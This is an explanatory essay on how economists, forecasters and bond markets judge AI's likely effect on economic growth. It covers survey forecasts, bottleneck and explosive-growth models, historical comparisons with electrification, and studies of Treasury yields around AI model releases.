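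Of the economists, 43 study growth and technological change and 24 study AI. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two took part. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

Each scenario describes the tasks AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, help laboratories rapidly improve solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI can do years of research in months or days, run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and write a prize-worthy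 book and negotiate its contract, and robots can work in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. People who work on AI were hardly more optimistic, giving moderate or rapid progress a 62% chance, compared with the economists' 61%.

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

The table gives each group's median forecast for annual US economic growth. The overall forecasts take everything into account, and the others assume the rapid scenario.

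| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Rapid AI, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.5% would be fast by recent standards. The last ten-year period in which US growth averaged more than that was 1992 to 2001. That rate would also make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. The economists were very unsure about the figure. If AI advanced rapidly, the median economist saw a one in ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1%, and the same chance that it would be above 7%.

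The median economist expects labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55% under rapid AI. The researchers attribute about 60% of the fall under rapid AI to the technology itself, equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs, based on a comparison of the rapid and slow forecasts. Most of the rest reflects trends such as an ageing population.

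Even the overall forecast of 2.5% includes some effect of AI, and it is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

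The economists also expect AI to spread slowly. Generative AI assisted about 3% of American working hours in 2024, and they expect it to assist 10% by 2030, or only 24% if AI advances rapidly. The measure leaves out work that AI does entirely by itself, but the rapid-progress forecast still implies that most people would spend most of their working day without using machines that outperform them.

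Slow adoption cannot easily explain the forecasts for the 2040s. By then businesses would have had at least fifteen years to adopt the AI of the rapid scenario, yet economists still expected growth of only 3.5%. They may think adoption takes longer than that, or that something else holds growth back. They may also expect a boom in the 2030s, a decade neither growth question covered. The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are weaker evidence of rapid AI's effects, because the technology in the scenario need not exist until the end of 2030.

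### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about growth

When economists are told to assume rapid AI progress, they raise their growth forecasts by only about one percentage point, so doubt about the technology is not mainly why they expect near-normal growth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. Convincing economists that rapid AI progress is certain would close only about a tenth of the gap between their forecast and his.

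Karger and colleagues also measured why economists' forecasts differ from one another. They used variance, a standard measure of how widely numbers are spread. Imagine picking one of the scenarios at random, according to the economists' probabilities, then picking an economist, and then drawing a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible. The result will vary from draw to draw for four reasons. (The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation.)

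| Why the growth rate for 2025–2029 varies | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreements about how fast AI will progress and about what it would do to the economy together account for 16.4% of the variance, but those about the speed of progress contribute almost nothing. The figures for the late 2040s are similar (19.4% and 0.3%).

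The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. The same disagreement would change the forecast far more if they expected rapid progress to cause explosive growth.

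This helps reconcile the result with Tom Cunningham's view that forecasters disagree mainly about AI rather than economics. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Some assume that AI will soon be able to do nearly all work, and others that it will affect a small share of tasks. Karger and colleagues instead compared economists who were all imagining the same three scenarios.

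Some of the economists' apparent disagreement about economics could come from picturing different machines when they read the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written explanations suggest that people read the scenarios similarly. They also acknowledge that the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. But they found the same pattern among LEAP's panellists, who in February 2026 rated the rapid scenario more likely than the survey's respondents had, yet made much the same economic forecasts.

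### How slow tasks hold back fast ones

A builder who can draw up plans instantly still has to lay the bricks. Suppose a product takes one hour to make, and a share s of that hour goes on tasks that AI makes k times faster. If the product always needs the same mix of tasks, it now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If AI makes half the work 100 times faster, output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Speeding up that half by a factor of a million instead would raise output by only another 1%. But if AI sped up 90% of the work by a factor of 100, output would rise about ninefold.

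So the share of work that AI can speed up soon matters much more than how good AI is at that work. A machine that proves theorems thousands of times faster than people has an enormous k, but mathematicians do a tiny share of the economy's work. The formula also assumes that people freed from the fast tasks move to the slow ones. If they don't, the builder's firm draws up more plans but builds no more houses than before.

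In practice, people can often change the mix of tasks. If plans become almost free, a builder might use more detailed ones that waste less brickwork. Economists describe this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly people shift towards whatever becomes relatively cheaper. With a constant elasticity, output rises by a factor of

((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

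When σ is 0, this reduces to the first formula. When σ is 1, the factor is k^s. The table shows the results when AI speeds up half the work.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain if that half becomes 100 times faster | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 50.5 times | No limit |

Much of the dispute about growth is over whether this elasticity is above or below 1. If it is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on the fast tasks as those tasks get cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, that share falls from half to about 9% in the example, so later improvements to the fast tasks have little effect on growth. The economist William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in Mozart's time, so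 live music becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and have built the idea into a model of the whole economy. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that they suggest output could be 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

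Daron Acemoglu's widely quoted estimate of 0.07 points a year comes from a simpler calculation. Acemoglu starts with a finding that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy, and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of the labour cost of each raises productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade. But according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got a median estimate of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's.

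A bottleneck limits how much a technology can raise output, but not how quickly that increase happens. If AI doubles output over thirty years, it adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, compared with about 15 if the doubling takes five years. Anyone who thinks AI could speed up half of all work, and still expects normal growth, must also expect businesses to adopt it slowly.

### Forty years of factory electrification

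The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and did not provide half until about 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and had to turn the whole system even when only a few machines were working. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.

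The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to abandon a steam-powered factory that still made money, and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories. Productivity in American manufacturing accelerated sharply only in the 1920s. David found that the spread of these motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

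An office that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that connected an electric motor to its old shafts. AI should still spread faster than motors did, because it runs on computers that people already own. It might also help redesign the office, which a motor could not do for a factory. The electric motor is therefore weak evidence that AI will take forty years to spread, but better evidence that the gains will depend on reorganisation and that user counts will overstate them until that happens.

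Electricity transformed the economy but left long-run growth much as before. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes an article in which Jones lists inventions of the past 150 years, including electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of them also made research more productive, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown at a trend rate above 3% a year.

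This record is good evidence against assuming that an important technology must speed up growth. But growth might have slowed without a regular supply of such inventions. In that case, AI could matter as much as electricity and still only keep growth near 2%.

### Costs that come before the gains

Reorganisation can also distort the statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why a general-purpose technology may at first seem to lower productivity.

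Suppose a firm has 100 employees and makes 100 units of output. It assigns ten of them to reorganise its records and train colleagues to use AI, so output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics count the ten employees' hours but not the systems they are creating. A few years later, the firm makes 120 units with the same 100 employees. The statistics now overstate the improvement, because they count the extra output but not the systems that helped to produce it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

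Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that measured US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher if official figures had counted such investments related to computers and software.

The J-curve gives optimists a reason not to be discouraged by weak productivity figures, but it does not show that a boom is coming. A firm that wasted its employees' time on a useless system would have the same initial dip in productivity. Only a later rise can distinguish a useful investment from a wasted one, and by then most of the decisions that depended on the forecast will have been made.

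### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay behind the talk discussed earlier, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend these arguments about adoption into a general view of AI. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, because people, organisations and laws change slowly.

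They see delays at each stage from invention to diffusion. Passing a law exam does not show that a language model can do a lawyer's job, much of which is harder to test. Companies then have to build products and find out how those products fail in use. Where failures can kill people, companies can expand only gradually, as the driverless-car companies found. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

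Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the number of people who use AI doesn't show how much they use it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. As AI improves, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more human work to consist of deciding what AI should do and checking the results. People would then remain a bottleneck partly by choice, because firms and regulators would want someone to be responsible.

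Their account fits the history of electricity and driverless cars well. It would fit AI much less well if one general system could learn a new job as an employee does, by reading the instructions and asking questions. Companies would then not need to develop a separate product for each industry, so much of the delay between invention and widespread use would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems will arrive soon. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, and the Forecasting Research Institute's later results count against that. But that prediction was about capability, so they could be wrong about it and still be right about adoption.

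### How growth could explode

Economists who take explosive growth seriously mostly use the same theories as those who do not. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argues that if AI can replace human labour, the best models of growth support a very large acceleration, at least for a while.

In a standard model, investment alone cannot keep growth high. A firm that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less than the last. If machines can do the people's jobs as well, this limit disappears, and the growth rate is

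share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose a country invests 25% of its output, each dollar of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5% of the machines wear out annually. Growth is about 3.3% a year. If each dollar of machines instead produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 20%. But computer chips become obsolete quickly, and if 20% of the machines needed replacing every year, growth in the second case would be only 5%.

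Growth in this example is fast but steady. It could keep accelerating if AI also did the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises the theory with a number, r, which measures how much progress additional research effort produces. Each doubling of effort doubles AI's efficiency r times, so if r is 2, efficiency doubles twice. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more than enough researchers to keep up the pace, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, and progress fades.

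Estimates of r from the history of three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Computing power could also be a bottleneck in AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor and computing power can substitute for each other. The estimate varies with the model. In the version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so a vast supply of AI researchers would achieve little without more computing power.

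Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which lets the same computers run more AI researchers, from capability, which lets AI do tasks that previously needed a person. In the paper's model, rapid progress needs improvements in both. Greater capability alone cannot sustain acceleration because it spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Greater efficiency alone also fails if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, because those tasks come to dominate the cost of research.

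But a bottleneck lasts only until the tasks that cause it are automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the models of Jones and Tonetti with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. In the formula for fixed proportions, s would keep rising towards 1 instead of staying at a half. At s = 0.99 and k = 100, output rises fiftyfold.

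Jones's own work shows how much depends on this assumption. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three possible paths for the US economy to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues imagined AI that could do more than this, but they were told to allow for delays before anyone used it, whereas the extreme scenario assumes that AI is already doing the work.

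### Treating AI as a one-time shock

Critics of the low forecasts complain that many economists measure what AI can do today, estimate the savings, and then assume the technology won't improve. Acemoglu's calculation does roughly this. It applies estimates of exposure to AI and cost savings from the early years of chatbots to the whole following decade, so in his forecast AI raises productivity modestly once and has no lasting effect on growth.

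The largest omission is AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses this effect in a single sentence, arguing that large-scale advances are unlikely within ten years. The post calls it probably the most powerful channel and argues that even without an explosion, wider use of AI in research could double the rate of productivity growth. Given AI's results in mathematics since then, Acemoglu's dismissal now needs a better defence, although proving theorems is still far from developing a new drug or making houses cheaper.

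Coey makes a similar complaint about Jones and Tonetti's model, which treats all new ideas alike even though companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding production back. The model also does not separately account for AI that improves itself, and its parameters come from more than forty years of data in which nothing like today's AI existed. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

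Some economists may never have considered what would happen if computers could do everything that people can. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham (2026) admits to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking this question.

The charge does not fit everyone. Karger and colleagues asked economists to imagine machines that do years of research in months, and the median growth forecast for the 2040s was still 3.5%. Some people who build models of explosive growth are also cautious. Under its default settings, a model from Epoch AI produces growth of about 30% a year by 2035, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth in the United States within ten years.

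### What double-digit growth would require

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but still think annual economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They suspect that most people who predict such rates would hesitate to predict an economy that much larger.

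Economists who expect near-normal growth agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, but argue that several things would have to happen for it to occur in reality. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on scarce land or on services they want from other people. Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest enough to produce it. AI would also have to speed up research across the economy, without AI-driven cyberattacks destroying much of the gain.

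Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5%, which they call massive, a more reasonable baseline. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected much less, 3.5%, even with rapid AI progress. Moll and Imas have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year up to 2033. They would still win if growth reached 10%, so the bet would do little to test their forecast against a forecast of 10%.

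These conditions depend on one another, and some are stricter than explosive growth requires. For example, if AI took over a large share of work quickly enough, growth could reach 10% for a few years even with many jobs still unautomated.

### Productivity and adoption in 2026

Recent gains in American productivity do not settle the dispute. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

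The faster trend began three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it. One quarter's figure is also a poor guide, because productivity jumps around from quarter to quarter. The yearly rate of 2.1% is close to the 2.0% a year that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast for productivity growth up to 2030, both overall and in the slow scenario. They forecast 2.5% in the moderate scenario and 3.2% in the rapid one. Several years of productivity growth above 3% would be much stronger evidence that the economists had been too cautious.

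The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). Statisticians calculated the productivity figure before this revision, so they may raise it too. The revision mainly reflected higher investment and consumer spending, and much recent investment has gone into building AI rather than using it. Wall Street economists expect growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026), partly because they expect AI investment to rise more slowly.

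Economists nevertheless expect AI to spread. In a September survey by the World Economic Forum, 97% of chief economists thought adoption would increase over the next year, and 69% expected meaningful productivity gains, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026). In a Financial Times poll of 94 economists, reported in UDN's *金融時報調查*, 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity markedly in many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years. Neither survey specified how large the gains had to be, so an economist who expects growth to rise from 2% to 2.5% could give the optimistic answer in both and still agree with the median forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey.

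These are expectations rather than measurements. The OECD found that fewer than 10% of people use AI for work every day, so most of the adoption is probably still to come. Optimists can argue that productivity has already risen even though most people don't yet use AI intensively. Sceptics can argue that four years of chatbots have changed working habits much less than the number of users suggests.

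The job market shows no sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Young workers may be an exception. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But researchers in Denmark found similar falls that were largely unrelated to whether a firm had adopted AI, so AI may not be the cause.

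Workers' share of economic output also fell in the third quarter, to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Models in which machines replace people predict such a fall, but the share had already been declining for two decades before ChatGPT. Goldman Sachs' chief US economist, David Mericle, does not expect AI's displacement of workers to speed up before 2028.

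## What bond markets do when new AI models are released

Bond investors can lose a lot of money if they misjudge growth, whereas the economists who forecast near-normal growth will lose little if they are wrong. Investors' behaviour is therefore a useful check on what people say in surveys.

A government bond is a loan that pays fixed sums on fixed dates. Its yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at today's price and holding it until the last payment, so the yield falls when the price rises. The US Treasury also sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yields are a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate, the return after inflation. Treasury bonds have no direct connection to any AI company, so if their yields change when AI news arrives, investors have probably changed their minds about the wider economy.

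### Why growth and extinction should both raise real rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people expect this, borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings and real interest rates rise. People who expect humanity to die out within ten years also have little reason to save, so that belief should raise rates too. Uncertainty lowers rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work tend to save more.

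Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to AI that either pushes world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. A standard formula combines the three effects:

real rate = ρ + γ × g − ½ × γ² × V

Here ρ is impatience, which includes any yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and V is the variance of that growth, a measure of uncertainty. The last term, γ, is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

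If γ is 1, impatience is 1% and nobody is uncertain, growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point.

Enough uncertainty about growth can lower the real rate even when expected growth rises. If γ is 2 and investors are sure of 2% growth, the real rate is 5%. If they instead expect 5% growth on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the rate falls to 1 + 10 − 8 = 3%.

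Expected growth raises interest rates only if it also makes extra money less valuable to people. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if new products keep extra money as useful as before. Fear of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to test the link between growth and interest rates. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But the longest record runs from 1985 to 2022, too short to contain two separate 20-year periods, and growth stayed within an ordinary range throughout.

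Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth should raise future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and the prospect of extinction should lower share prices.

### What high real rates in 2026 can show

Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

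Real rates have since risen. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that the real yield on 30-year US bonds was around 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the formula implies growth of only 2% at that rate. A confident forecast of explosive growth would go with a real rate of 31%.

The rise in yields also has simpler explanations. Large technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for the whole of 2025, and the US government was borrowing about 6% of national output. Both compete for the same savings. *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, a Reuters column by Mike Dolan, argues that investors are also starting to expect higher productivity from AI. Professional forecasters apparently did not share this expectation. In the Wall Street Journal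 survey described in Mint's *Why economists think higher bond yields are here to stay*, they raised their forecast for the ten-year yield at the end of 2026 from 4.4% in July to 5.1% in October, but hardly changed their growth forecasts.

Short-term yields rose most. By early October, the two-year yield had risen 1.17 percentage points over the year and the 30-year yield only 0.49, according to Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026). If investors had come to expect a boom in the 2030s, long-term yields should have risen more than short-term ones.

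Investors could still take an extreme outcome seriously without much effect on yields. Suppose they see a 10% chance that within 30 years humanity will be either extinct or so rich that a bond's payments no longer matter to anyone. By the same theory, this adds only about 0.35 points to a 30-year yield, and government borrowing could easily hide an effect of that size. To detect it, researchers need to look at how yields move when news about AI arrives.

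### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines Treasury yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important new model. On average, yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 1%. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) fell too, so lower inflation expectations cannot be the whole explanation.

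The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Outside testers had early access to several of the models, which may explain the timing.

Yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to check whether the pattern could be luck. A computer picks 30 trading days at random, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measures how yields moved around them. It repeats this 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the one around the real releases, luck is a poor explanation.

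Random dates produced a change in ten-year Treasury yields as extreme as the one around model releases less than 1% of the time, using a window of 15 trading days on either side. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 4%. Testing many bonds makes it likely that at least one will show an unusual result by chance, and correcting for this raises the figures to 4% and 13%. The evidence that yields fell around releases is therefore fairly good for the shorter window and weaker for the longer one.

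The test assumes that release dates are as good as random within each year. But companies may rush out a model when a rival releases one, so Andrews and Farboodi also ran a test that keeps the actual spacing between releases and shifts the yield data backwards and forwards in time. After the same correction, this test gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one.

Other news may also have moved the market around the same time as the releases. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. But leaving out any single date changed the results little. Andrews and Farboodi also drew their random dates from days with other market news, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions, and the releases that brought good news about AI progress still stood out for long-term bonds.

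### Good and bad news about AI progress

Andrews and Farboodi classified releases as good or bad news about the rate of progress using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will be publicly known. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast moved earlier around that time, and as bad news if it moved later.

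The table shows how often random dates produced such an extreme change in yields, after correcting for the number of bonds.

| Releases | Number | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 4% | 13% |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | 17 | 0.7% | 4% |
| AGI forecast moved later | 13 | 98% | 74% |

Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. A clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other does not prove that the groups differ, but Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases by how far the AGI forecast moved and by how far yields moved. In the shorter window, bigger shifts towards earlier AGI went with bigger falls in yields. The correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. In the longer window it was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

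Yields did not rise around the bad-news releases, although slower progress might be expected to raise yields if faster progress lowers them. Those releases may not have been very bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the 17 good-news ones. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has stayed above 95% since then.

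### The size of the implied change in beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model, similar to the formula above, to estimate what investors would have to believe. They looked at the part of TIPS yields covering ten to twenty years ahead, which fell about 0.098 percentage points more around the average release than around other dates.

If γ is 2, the formula multiplies expected growth by two, so a 0.098-point fall in the rate implies that expected annual consumption growth fell by 0.049 points. The fall in the rate could instead reflect a 0.098-point drop in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, or a mixture of the two changes.

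Over 30 releases, these small changes would add up to a 1.47-point fall in expected growth in three years, enough to turn a forecast of 2% into one of about 0.5%. The yearly chance investors gave to an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. To fall that far, it must have started high enough to imply at least a one in four chance of extinction or limitless abundance per decade, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Neither drop is believable unless news between releases pushed beliefs back up. Andrews and Farboodi also regard the estimates as surprisingly large and the model's assumptions as implausible.

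Changing fears of extinction cannot fully explain how bond prices moved around the releases. Extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the price of one relative to the other. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

### How good news about AI could lower yields

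The simple model treats everyone in the economy as one person. More realistic models allow yields to fall even when investors expect faster growth.

One possibility is that AI's gains go mainly to people who own shares. People who buy safe bonds might then save more because they expect to be poorer, especially if AI makes their work less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero.

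Wealthy people save a larger share of their money than others. If AI makes them richer, they may put some of the gains into safe bonds, which would push yields down. This explanation, from the economist Ricardo Caballero, doesn't require anyone to expect to become poorer.

A third explanation is that investors might accept a lower yield because faster growth would bring in more tax and make the national debt easier to repay. If investors thought the debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found that it mostly moved no differently around the releases than around random dates. This evidence is only suggestive, because they looked at five-year insurance, while yields also fell on much longer bonds.

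Investors may also have saved more as a precaution. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, uncertainty about long-run growth would lower yields more for distant years than for nearer ones, because small differences in growth compound. They found hardly any such pattern. But their test covers only uncertainty about the whole economy. Millions of workers could agree about how fast the economy will grow and still save more because they worry about their own jobs.

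MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* describes an earlier version of the study. In the article, Farboodi suggests that investors may expect AI to displace workers or to benefit entrepreneurs at everyone else's expense, but says there is no specific evidence for either explanation. Andrews had thought any effect would probably be a rise in growth expectations, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising".

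Yields cannot show which explanation is right, because a bond's price combines many different beliefs. A yield that falls by 0.1 points looks the same whether the buyers are frightened workers or newly rich shareholders. Share prices might help, since the two explanations that involve wealthy investors imply that good AI news makes shareholders richer. Apart from brief periods early in the window, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually around the releases. This counts a little against those two explanations, but share prices vary so much that a modest gain would be hard to detect.

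Some investors reason this way. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from one of the world's largest bond investors, suggests that AI could lower rates for some years through precautionary saving and safer government debt, even if it eventually raises growth. But the paper cites Andrews and Farboodi, so it isn't independent evidence of what investors were thinking when the models were released.

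### Yields rise around open-weight models

Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that they run only on computers their developers control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machines. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the analysis with 47 releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one. The effect for the two groups combined was close to zero.

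The result makes it harder to argue that yields simply respond to progress in AI, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus users moved their AGI forecasts by similar amounts after releases of both. Investors may care who will profit. Open models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed ones of similar ability, so they may spread the gains more widely. Open models may also encourage companies to borrow to buy their own computers, which would push rates up.

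Open models also tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren found that yields did not differ meaningfully by a model's performance, its distance from the leading models or, among open releases, whether it was Chinese. They also did not differ meaningfully by whether the AGI forecast moved earlier or later, which conflicts with one of Andrews and Farboodi's main findings. The studies cover different models, and the later one runs to the end of 2025, but a pattern that depends on which releases are included may not be very robust. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, yields still fell around good-news releases, though less clearly.

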